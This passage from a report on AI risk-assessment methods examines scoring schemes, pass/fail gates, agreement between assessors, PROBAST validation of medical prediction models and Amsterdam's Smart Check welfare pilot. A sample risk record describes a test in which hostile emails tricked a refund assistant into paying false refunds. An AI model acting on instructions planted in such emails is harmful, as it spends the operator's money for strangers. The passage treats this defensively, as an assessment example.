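The rule for missing information is worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. The questions about data alone are worth 55 points, so a department that knows little about a supplier's data could get a much lower score than one that has investigated. Giving unknown risks the highest score would remove this advantage.

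The scores also depend on departments assessing themselves. A Treasury Board official told Kaye that the quality of the assessments varied, though it had improved over five years. Assessments by IT staff alone tended to be weaker than those that also involved lawyers and specialists in the field.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise recalculations of claims show 30 risk points and 29 points for safeguards. The safeguards earned no deduction, but the system was still in level I, the lowest. At that level, the department did not have to arrange a peer review or give notice that it was using the system. A few wrong answers can therefore matter most when they keep a system in level I, because nobody from outside has to check them.

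A simpler scheme shows the danger of judging compliance by a total score. The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) includes an example with 21 yes-or-no questions based on the EU AI Act, each worth one point. A system that scores below a chosen threshold is rated non-compliant, and one that scores 21 is rated fully compliant. With a threshold of 18, a company could pass without a risk management system, which one question covers, as long as it had nearly everything else. But a provider of a high-risk system can't make up for failing one legal duty by fulfilling the others. Questions answered "not applicable" aren't scored, so a team might also use that answer to avoid awkward questions.

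### Deciding by a gate

To pass the Danish Business Authority's AIRA, a system needs a yes on every question in the final module, rather than a minimum total score. Nagbøl and colleagues explain that they gave up on a score because the meaning of many answers depended on the context and on other answers. For example, no fixed number of points for opacity would suit every system, because an opaque model is a small problem if a caseworker can check each output in a minute and a serious one if the model rejects applications by itself.

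A gate's main advantage is that a strength in one area can't hide a failure in another. A very accurate model that discriminates unlawfully does not pass. This makes a gate the natural choice for legal duties. The UK toolkit's sample table treats even extreme legal risk as a matter of appetite. It lets an "eager" department take on a project with exceptional benefits even if the department would probably lose a court case over it. A public body that expects to lose in court because its system is unlawful should change the system, whatever the benefits.

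Gates can be gamed too, most easily when their wording is vague. Reviewers who want to approve a model can always answer yes to "Is the model interpretable enough?", and by the final meeting they may want to because they have spent a year on the project. A manager can also narrow the stated business need until the model meets it.

Long gates can make this worse. If a gate has twenty questions and each has a 5% chance of getting a mistaken no, a sound system would pass only about 36% of the time. Staff who see good projects blocked soon learn to answer yes regardless. A gate therefore works best with a few questions that have clear conditions, such as "Did the model catch at least 75% of the frauds in last year's applications?" A gate also can't show which of two passing systems is safer, or by how much a failing one missed.

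### Deciding by measured estimates

The third approach replaces ratings with measurements and estimates in real units. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) compare this to a home inspection, in which an expert examines a finished house without knowing exactly how it was built. They point to existing measures of accuracy, fairness, privacy leaks and resistance to attack, but concede that explainability is harder to measure.

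They also set out four conditions for a useful measure. It should give the same result whoever applies it, and it should measure what the organisation cares about. It should improve when the model improves, and a difference between two results should reflect a real difference in risk. Likelihood multiplied by impact fails this last condition, as the £10 million example shows.

For the grant model, the agency might estimate that it will wrongly investigate between 400 and 600 honest firms a year, at a cost of 120,000 to 180,000 euros. This is easier to discuss than a risk score of 12, and the agency can later compare it with what happened. The estimate should include the worst plausible loss as well as the average. A certain loss of £100,000 and a 1% chance of losing £10 million have the same expected value, but a small organisation might survive only the first.

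Teams can also manipulate the numbers. Piorkowski and colleagues mention more than 70 measures of fairness, so a team could calculate a dozen and report the one on which its model looks best. Using several measures makes this harder, but the measures may conflict, and they take expertise to interpret. Choosing the measure and the threshold before the test is a better safeguard.

The estimated probability of a rare event is hard to check. If a manager changes the chance of losing £10 million from 19% to 4%, the expected loss falls from £1.9 million to £400,000. If the loss does not occur, that is consistent with both probabilities. The team should therefore say whether each number came from a count in a test, a record of past incidents or somebody's guess.

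Combining measures into one grade brings back the problems of a total score. Piorkowski and colleagues note that a summary can hide critical details, and that caveats tend to disappear as people pass it on. Comparing systems also conflicts with assessing each one properly. Fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts faults in factory parts, but if assessors leave it out, the model's overall grade no longer means the same as a loan model's.

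A combination of methods is probably best. An organisation can use a rough total score to set how thorough the assessment has to be, and a short gate to enforce legal duties and minimum performance. For systems that pass the gate, managers can weigh estimated losses against benefits, marking which figures are guesses. They can also approve a smaller version of a system, such as the grant model for one scheme with a caseworker checking every flag.

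### Would another assessor give the same rating?

All of these methods depend on people's judgements, so an organisation should find out whether a second assessor, working alone, would reach the same ones. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but this can be flattering. Suppose that two assessors each review the same 200 systems and call 185 acceptable and 15 unacceptable:

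| | Second assessor: acceptable | Second assessor: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: acceptable | 173 | 12 |
| First assessor: unacceptable | 12 | 3 |

They agree on 176 systems, or 88%. But two people who picked 15 systems each at random would agree about 86% of the time, because both would call most systems acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

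Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or only 0.14. The table also shows how little the assessors agreed on rejections. Of the 27 systems that at least one assessor rejected, both rejected only three. Fleiss' kappa, which Lewis and colleagues used for their card-sorting exercise, extends the measure to more than two assessors.

When nearly every case falls into one category, a handful of disagreements can make kappa very low. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that counts close ratings as partial agreement. It is best to report the raw table of ratings as well.

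Three studies from 2026 measured agreement on AI risks, with very different results. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) reported the highest agreement. It examined a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. One person had scored 48 threats to the protocol, and eight others, half from universities and half from industry, then independently rated a sample of 25. All eight rated five of these threats, and four people rated each of the other twenty.

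For each threat, the raters answered 21 narrow questions, such as whether an attacker needs special access, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. Two raters' answers led to the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original scorer's band. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive than kappa to one category dominating, was 0.984. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.802, but with only 25 threats the true value could plausibly be between 0.52 and 0.98.

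These results are good, but the task was easier than a full assessment because the researchers had already identified and described the threats, so nobody could overlook one. Wide bands also hide differences in the answers, although near a boundary a small difference can change the band. One threat scored 7.2, and the "high" band starts at 7.0. By the study's formula, lowering one of its 21 answers by half a point would have reduced the score to 6.9, or "medium".

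Huang and colleagues found less agreement in October. Two assessors, using only specified files, independently scored 15 security measures from 0 to 3 in each of two software projects. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and differed by at most one point in 29. Kappa was 0.41, or between 0.58 and 0.73 when near misses received partial credit.

In half of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a measure a zero because they found no adequate evidence of it. In the 21 cases where at least one assessor found some, they agreed on only nine. They tended to disagree when a document described a security practice but no file showed that the software enforced it. For KServe, one of the two projects, one assessor gave vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2.

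Huang and colleagues seem to underestimate how much such differences could change the overall results. They consider a large change unlikely because most of the scores were only one level apart, but in seven of the twelve disagreements, one assessor gave a zero and the other did not. Under their own rules, a zero for an essential defence puts an attack in the most feasible category, so the step from 0 to 1 can matter more than any other. Their way of settling doubtful cases is sound, however. The two assessors look at the same files again, and if the evidence is still ambiguous, the lower score stands.

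Agreement was lowest among psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated the responses on eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor agreement.

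The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, than about those on attention disorders. Interviews suggested that they had understood the instructions but held different views of good care. One cared most about avoiding direct harm, another about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about cultural context. The third psychiatrist also wanted chatbots to say explicitly that they were AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for how clearly they set out their limits. In 163 of the 170 cases where the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on this scale, the third gave a 2, so an average of 3 would represent neither view.

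In the same study, the psychiatrists' ratings of the likelihood and severity of harm had a correlation of 0.914, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. The psychiatrists seem to have based both ratings on one overall impression of danger. If a company's assessors do the same, multiplying likelihood by impact to get a risk score adds little information and exaggerates that impression.

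With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how far the profession disagrees. The intraclass correlation also falls when most items get similar ratings, as they did from the third psychiatrist. And the three studies used different statistics, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. The same problem applies to a fourth study, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), in which five raters judged the risks, benefits and safeguards that workshop groups had proposed. Their agreement was between 0.69 and 0.85 on Kendall's W, which measures whether raters put items in the same order, so a rater who is always one point stricter than the others would not lower it.

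Still, the studies suggest how to improve agreement. It was high when assessors answered narrow questions about a fixed description and a formula calculated the result. It was lower when they had to decide whether a written promise counted as evidence, and lowest when they had to judge what a good response is. A company can resolve disagreements about evidence by specifying which file or test result earns which score. More detailed instructions probably won't resolve disagreements about what a good response is, because those are about values. The company should instead record the competing views and have a named person choose between them openly, because an average score would hide the choice.

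If two competent people regularly give the same system a 6 and a 15, a release decision based on whether the score is above 10 depends mostly on who did the scoring. A quick way to check for this is to have two people rate ten risks separately before they discuss them. Even high agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right, because assessors with the same blind spots will agree with each other.

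### What to write down

The final record should let somebody who was not at the meeting understand the decision and notice when it no longer holds. For the refund assistant, one entry might read:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A stranger's email makes the assistant pay a false refund |
| Evidence | Test of 12 November, with model version and settings on file: 200 hostile emails, 6 false forms, 2 refunds paid. The payment software refused every direct request above 50 euros |
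| Measures in place | Limits of 50 euros per refund and 2,000 euros a day; refunds only to the original payment method |
| Residual risk | At most 2,000 euros a day while the limits work. Likely loss under 500 euros a month, which is a guess. Honest customers may have to wait if an attacker uses up the daily limit |
| Disagreement | The security lead rated the likelihood 4 and the product manager rated it 2. The owner used 4 |
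| Owner and decision | The head of payments accepts the risk until 31 March and can switch off refunds at any time |
| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model, the assistant gets a new tool or permission, or refunds reach the daily limit twice in a month |

The residual risk is what remains after the measures, so its estimate should count only measures that already work. A filter that the team plans to install after release should not lower the estimate, because the system won't have it at release. Someone should also check that the measures have not moved the risk elsewhere, as the daily limit partly does here.

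The owner needs the authority to act, such as being able to switch off refunds without first asking three managers. The decision should also have an end date. Without one, a temporary exception can last as long as the product.

The events that reopen the release decision should be specific enough that somebody will notice them, such as a new model version or a drift alarm. "If circumstances change" is too vague. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to complete their assessment when design begins and again before the system goes into production. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall into the two highest levels.

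## Testing checklists against known outcomes

Two assessors can give a system the same rating and both be wrong, so testing a checklist also means comparing its ratings with what happened later. This requires many systems assessed with the same checklist, and a later result for each one that does not depend on the assessors' opinion. Both exist for medical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing an illness. Researchers publish thousands of these models a year, and other teams test some of them on new patients. PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool) has been a standard checklist for judging them since 2019.

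### What PROBAST covers

PROBAST has 20 questions in four domains, and reviewers answer them from the published paper. These are some of the questions in simplified form:

| Domain | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Participants | Did the researchers use suitable data? Do their patients represent the people the model is for? |
| Predictors (the model's inputs) | Did staff record the inputs without knowing how each patient fared? Will every input be available when someone uses the model? |
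| Outcome | Did the researchers determine the outcome in the same way for every patient, and without looking at the inputs? |
| Analysis | Did they have enough patients? Did they handle missing data properly? Did they correct for overfitting? |

A "yes" is always a good sign. In the usual scoring, a single "no" makes its domain high risk, and one high-risk domain makes the whole model high risk.

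"Risk" here means risk of bias. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), an update of the checklist, defines this as the potential for systematic error in estimates of a model's performance. A high rating therefore means that the published figures may be biased, not that the model is dangerous to patients. The rating is also unrelated to the high-risk class in the EU AI Act.

### A test on 556 heart and stroke models

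*Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) examined whether models with bad ratings do worse on new patients. It used a registry of cardiovascular disease models published between 1990 and March 2015.

The study began with 102 models, 52 for stroke and 50 chosen at random from the rest. Two reviewers applied the full checklist to each model without knowing how it had performed in later tests. They rated 98 of the 102 at high risk of bias, almost always because of the checklist's analysis domain.

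The full checklist took up to an hour per model and required expertise in both medicine and statistics. Venema and colleagues therefore chose six questions that a trained research assistant could answer in about 15 minutes:

- Did the researchers determine the outcome properly?
- Did they have enough cases for the number of inputs they tried? With 60 strokes and 20 possible inputs, for example, there are only three cases per input.
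- Did they handle measurements such as age properly, or did they lose information by cutting them into crude groups?
- Did they deal properly with missing data?
- Did they avoid choosing inputs by testing each one on its own?
- Did they correct for overfitting?

This short form flagged 96 of the 98 models that the full checklist had rated high-risk, and none of the other four. It could not have flagged any of those four, because its six questions come from the full checklist and a model that fails one of them fails both versions.

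Research assistants then applied the short form to all 556 models in the registry that had at least one external validation. They rated 527 at high risk (95%), 20 at low risk and 9 as unclear. For 1,147 of the validations, papers reported the AUC both in the developers' data and on the new patients. Venema and colleagues calculated the change between the two like this:

change = [(validation AUC − 0.5) − (development AUC − 0.5)] / (development AUC − 0.5) × 100%

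The result is the percentage change in a model's advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) when it is tested on new patients. If the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the change is (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.20, or −50%, although the AUC itself falls by only a seventh.

| Rating | Validations | Median change | Middle half of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 28 | −0.9% | −6.2% to +4.2% |
| High risk of bias | 1,113 | −11.7% | −33.3% to +2.6% |
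| Unclear | 6 | −13.3% | −25.7% to −4.1% |

A model's AUC of 0.80 in development would fall to about 0.797 if the model was rated low-risk and 0.765 if it was rated high-risk, based on the median change for each rating.

Some of this difference could arise because the new patients were more similar to the original ones in some validations than in others. Among validations on closely similar patients, the gap was smaller, with medians of −1.4% and −8.8%. When Venema and colleagues adjusted for similarity and many other factors, including sample size and whether the same people had built and tested the model, they estimated a gap of 16.8 percentage points, though the true gap could plausibly be from 6 to 28 points. A gap of 16.8 points corresponds to an AUC difference of 0.02 for models that start at 0.60 and 0.07 for models that start at 0.90.

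Each extra year between a model's development and its validation was associated with a further loss of 1.2 points, so a 14-year gap went with about as large a loss as a high-risk rating.

### What the rating is worth to a buyer

The rating does seem to have some predictive value, but a hospital could hardly use it to choose a model. If ten models were picked at random from the 556, there would be a 59% chance that all ten were rated high risk. In other fields the rating separates models even less. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, a review of validation studies, reports 1,417 PROBAST assessments, only seven of which gave a low-risk rating.

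The scoring rule is partly responsible, since one minor fault leads to the same rating as five serious ones. Models rated high-risk also varied widely in later performance. In a quarter of their validations they lost at least a third of their advantage over guessing, while in another quarter they improved by 2.6% or more. Venema and colleagues suggest that an intermediate category might help. In a preliminary analysis, they found that models with fewer faults on the short form generally lost less of their advantage. A buyer should therefore probably count the faults rather than stop at the first one.

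A large fall in the AUC also doesn't mean the model performs poorly on new data. Overfitting inflates the AUC in the developers' own data, and the formula counts it as a loss when that inflation disappears. Suppose one model falls from 0.90 to 0.82, a change of −20%, while another stays at 0.72. The first probably has the worse rating, but a hospital that needs to rank patients by risk should prefer it if both results come from similar patients.

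The rating is more useful for deciding how far to trust a developer's figures. If a hospital knows only that a model with a high-risk rating scored 0.80 in development, it should expect about 0.765 and not be surprised by 0.70. Once the hospital has results from its own patients, the rating adds little.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because the low-risk group contains only 28 validations. Of the 1,382 models in the registry, 60% had never been externally validated, and these could behave differently from the rest. At least one of the two AUCs was also missing for 38% of the registry's validations.

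The AUC also does not measure calibration. A model could predict twice every patient's true risk and still rank the patients perfectly. Venema and colleagues think faults in development might damage calibration more than ranking, but papers reported calibration too inconsistently for a comparison.

The study also does not show that fixing the faults would improve a model. Teams that handle missing data well may also have better data, more money or more experienced statisticians. A weaker team that learned to give the right answers on the form might not build better models.

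Finally, most of these were conventional statistical models, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. Small datasets cause overfitting in neural networks too, so the general lesson probably carries over. But the question about testing inputs one at a time makes little sense for a network that learns from the pixels of a scan, and the gap may be a different size for neural networks.

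### The same pattern in brain injury

In 2022, a team that included some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with 18 regression models that predict how patients fare after a moderate or severe brain injury. Other researchers had validated these models 245 times. The median change was +8% for models at low risk of bias and −18% for those at high risk. This difference was in the same direction as for the heart and stroke models, but larger.

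This is weaker confirmation than 245 validations might suggest. Only four models, from two development studies, had a low-risk rating, and one family of models, IMPACT, accounted for 127 of the validations. The result may reflect one project's success as much as the checklist's value. The mix of patients can also affect the AUC. Clinical trials often admit a narrow range of patients, who are harder to rank because they are more alike. Models built on a broader group did worse when tested in a trial, but they were not necessarily badly built.

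### Whether PROBAST users agree

A checklist can't predict much if its result depends on who fills it in. Before discussing their ratings, the two reviewers of the 102 heart and stroke models gave the same overall rating in 90% of cases. But nearly every model was rated high risk, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.33. Agreement on individual questions ranged from 49% to 97%.

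*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues, 2023) gathered PROBAST ratings from 139 systematic reviews. Agreement was low, with kappa ranging from 0.04 to 0.26 for the domains and from −0.14 (worse than chance) to 0.49 for single questions.

Kappa was much higher in a later analysis of COVID-19 models, but that analysis used a version of kappa that treats the categories as equally common. Twenty-seven pairs of experts assessed 760 models, and their kappa for the overall rating was 0.82 for studies that developed a model and 0.78 for studies that validated one. With two categories, this version equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so the reviewers of the heart and stroke models, who agreed 90% of the time, would have scored 0.80 instead of 0.33. The COVID-19 experts may have been only about as consistent as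 those reviewers.

When the pairs of experts met to settle their differences, they changed answers to individual questions but never the overall rating. An organisation that wants only a high or low rating can probably skip these meetings. They are worthwhile if it wants to know which faults a model has, which is the more useful result.

Langenhuijsen and colleagues also found that ratings stayed about the same over the years, even as researchers published influential guidance on building prediction models. The guidance may have had no effect, or it may have been too recent to show one. The models might also have improved without a change in their ratings, because the reviewers disagreed so much and almost every model had the worst rating.

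### What changed in PROBAST+AI

The 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, is meant for any medical prediction model, whether its developers used conventional statistics or machine learning. It has 34 questions instead of 20, with 16 on how the model was built and 18 on how it was tested. Moons and colleagues separated the two because a model can be built well but tested badly, or the reverse. A buyer can trust the results of a sound test even if the model is badly built and the figures are disappointing, whereas a poor test doesn't show whether a well-built model performs well.

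New questions cover leakage between training and test data, and methods for handling rare outcomes. Developers sometimes add copies of rare cases so that the model learns more from them, which can make its predicted probabilities too high unless they correct for it afterwards. Fairness gets more attention throughout. The instructions state that a "no" does not automatically make a whole domain high risk and that assessors should use their judgement. This could reduce the number of high-risk ratings, but it also gives assessors more room to disagree.

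The questions come from expert consensus. Between 95 and 144 people responded to each of three survey rounds, and a question normally needed support from at least 80% of them. At a final meeting, 26 experts discussed the ten questions that were new or reworded. This is a reasonable way to collect what specialists know, but Moons and colleagues do not report comparing the new ratings with later performance, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The results for the heart and stroke models can't be assumed to apply to the new version, because it has different questions and reaches its verdict differently.

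Two later reviews show that ratings can reflect something other than bad methods. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the 2019 checklist because many of the papers it covered were written before the new checklist and lacked details such as how the developers had prevented leakage. Ratings under the new checklist would mainly have reflected this missing information.

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* added questions on machine learning to PROBAST, including one about testing on outside data. Any study without such a test was therefore rated at high risk of bias, however careful it was otherwise. To account for this, the review reported the risk of bias with and without that question, and separately stated how many studies had an outside test. Checklist writers could do the same, because finding a fault calls for a different response from not having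 tested for one.

### Screening COVID-19 research

During the first year of the pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. A team led by Michael Roberts of the University of Cambridge reviewed this work in 2021. The team searched for papers from January to October 2020 and found 2,212, of which 415 passed a first screening. It then used quality checklists for medical imaging research to narrow these to 62, which it assessed with PROBAST. It concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

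Some of the faults were serious. Several teams had compared scans from adults with COVID-19 with images from young children with pneumonia. A model could do well on such data by telling adults from children. A reviewer answering the question of whether the patients represent the people the model is for would catch this, as long as they traced the images to their source.

The review is good evidence that reviewers with checklists can find serious faults in a large body of published work. It is much weaker evidence that checklists predict failure, because the team judged the papers and did not run the models on new patients. Some rejected models may have worked, and their developers may only have left out details that the checklists required. The team also found the faults after publication, so the review can't show whether the developers would have avoided them by using the same checklists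 at the start.

### Matching new products with past incidents

PROBAST is of little use for a product such as an email assistant, which doesn't predict one fixed outcome and has no AUC. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) took another approach in *RiskLens*, which shows developers past failures relevant to their new product. They collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classified each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. RiskLens ranks the incidents by how many features they share with the product and how similar the descriptions are.

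For an email marketing tool, for example, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method, which compared only the wording of the descriptions, recommended a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. The phishing case is more useful to the makers of an email tool.

To test whether RiskLens would keep working on new products, Tang and colleagues built it with material up to October 2024 and tried it on 150 products from the following twenty months. For each product, they gave GPT-4o the top recommendation from each method, without saying which method had produced which, and asked it to pick the more relevant one. It picked the RiskLens recommendation for 128 products, or 85%, about the same as the 86% in an earlier test on older products.

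The ranking therefore held up over time, even though the share of products that were autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%. But the outcome in this test was a rating by GPT-4o, which had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so the test partly measures how well RiskLens imitates GPT-4o. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance. Nobody checked whether any of the 150 products later failed in the way suggested by the recommended incident.

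Tang and colleagues also asked 21 graduate students and researchers with AI experience to assess a product. The participants diagrammed their plans for judging its risks, explored the recommended incidents, and then revised the plans. They rated the revised plans higher than the originals on all eleven scales, including completeness and confidence. One participant said that their initial judgement was "just like a gut feeling" and that the incidents gave them a way to justify it.

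The study had no control group, as the researchers acknowledge, and no independent expert rated the plans. People who spend another hour on a plan will usually think it has improved, whatever tool they use. A second group given the same time and an ordinary checklist would have shown whether the incidents made a difference.

The participants also named considerations that the eight features had missed, such as vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues used these comments both to add 13 features and to rewrite the judging criteria. GPT-4o then preferred RiskLens in 91% of comparisons, up from 86%, but because the criteria had changed too, the increase doesn't show that the recommendations improved.

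### Opacity, security and law

None of the checklists described so far for explanations, security or legal duties comes with a test like the one on heart and stroke models. These checklists include Huang and colleagues' security framework and the Danish questionnaire AIRA.

Security teams have long ranked software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a severity score from 0 to 10. In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared these scores with records of which flaws attackers had actually used. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than picking flaws at random. A published working attack was a much better guide to which flaws to fix. Scores for AI systems could have the same weakness.

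Researchers can test PROBAST because they can calculate the same figure, the AUC, before and after. The other areas have no such common measure:

| Area | What a rating could be compared with | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | How often staff overrule wrong outputs; how often a regulator or court finds an explanation inadequate | Many organisations don't record the first, and few people contest a decision |
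| Security | Breaches, or how often hired attackers succeed | A weak system may escape because nobody attacked it, and victims may keep quiet |
| Law | Fines and judgments | Cases take years and often end in a settlement; the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 |

Hiring attackers is probably the most practical way to start testing checklists. A group of companies could score their systems with a security checklist, seal the scores, and give the same outside team one week to attack each system. If the systems with good scores were breached as often as the others, the companies would know that the checklist was not measuring security.

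The main obstacle to testing a checklist against failures in live use is the number of systems needed. Suppose that 10% of systems with a good rating fail seriously within a year, compared with 20% of those with a bad rating. A study would need about 400 systems, half with each rating, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The Danish Business Authority had put 22 systems into use, so it would have to pool its records with those of many other organisations. They would all need to use the same checklist and agree on what counts as a serious failure.

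## What happened when organisations used checklists

No checklist outside medicine seems to have had a test as large as PROBAST's, so the remaining evidence comes from organisations that used checklists and from auditors who examined how well they used them. One of the best-documented cases is Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists who gained access to the city's screening model, Smart Check. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening.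 It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them finding real errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

The city took most of the steps a careful checklist would include. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, the city also completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and other risk analyses.

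The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, objected that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some inputs in response but went ahead with the experiment.

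The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, notes that more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The earlier share-of-positives calculation is based on this mismatch. The labels were also partly subjective, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices as well as their skill.

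### Four ways to measure the same bias

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

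How biased a model looks depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
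| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset needed an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, and a difference like this makes it impossible to satisfy every measure.

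Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 applications in group A and 40 of 100 in group B need an investigation. In each group, a model catches 75% of the applications that need one and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't, so its error rates are the same for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong flags | 8 | 6 |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 23% | 36% |
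| Share of flags that were wrong | 8 / 23 = 35% | 6 / 36 = 17% |

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That is a reasonable aim, but applicants with nothing wrong in their files can then face different risks of being flagged depending on their group. If the model in the example wrongly flagged 6 people in each group, the risk would be 7.5% in group A (6 of 80) and 10% in group B (6 of 60). A checklist question about whether the team tested for bias would not reveal this choice. The team should have to name the measure it used and explain why it chose it.

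To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants who needed an investigation and to non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the other two groups. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false positives. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain areas.

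### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023, the city used the reweighted model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. Investigations increased, although the model was supposed to reduce them, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. The city sent every application with a risk score above 0.56 to investigators, and scores from a model trained mostly on positive cases tend to be too high for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess flagging. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about one application in six, a gap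 of at least 22% between the sexes would arise by chance in about one pilot in thirteen.

The city had little to compare these results with. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could check whether caseworkers would have been fairer on the same applications. A silent trial would have allowed this comparison and spared applicants the wrongful investigations.

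Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte.

### A failed process or a successful test?

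De Zwart told Pulitzer Center that the city had used every tool in the responsible-AI toolkit and had still gone ahead with something fundamentally wrong. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, worried that the protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether profiling welfare applicants is justified at all. The council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

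There is also a good case that the process worked. The city stated in advance what the model had to achieve, tested it in stages and stopped after 1,600 applications. Its failure was small and cheap compared with an earlier Dutch scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years.

The written assessments and expert reviews seem to deserve less credit than the tests. The model passed the assessments and reviews but didn't work, and the city abandoned it only after measuring what happened to real applications. But people could have used the paperwork better. A reviewer who asked how the training cases differed from ordinary applicants might have found the difference between 50% and 7% before the pilot. The Participation Council's objection about proportionality was also available in 2022,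 and no bias test could have resolved it.

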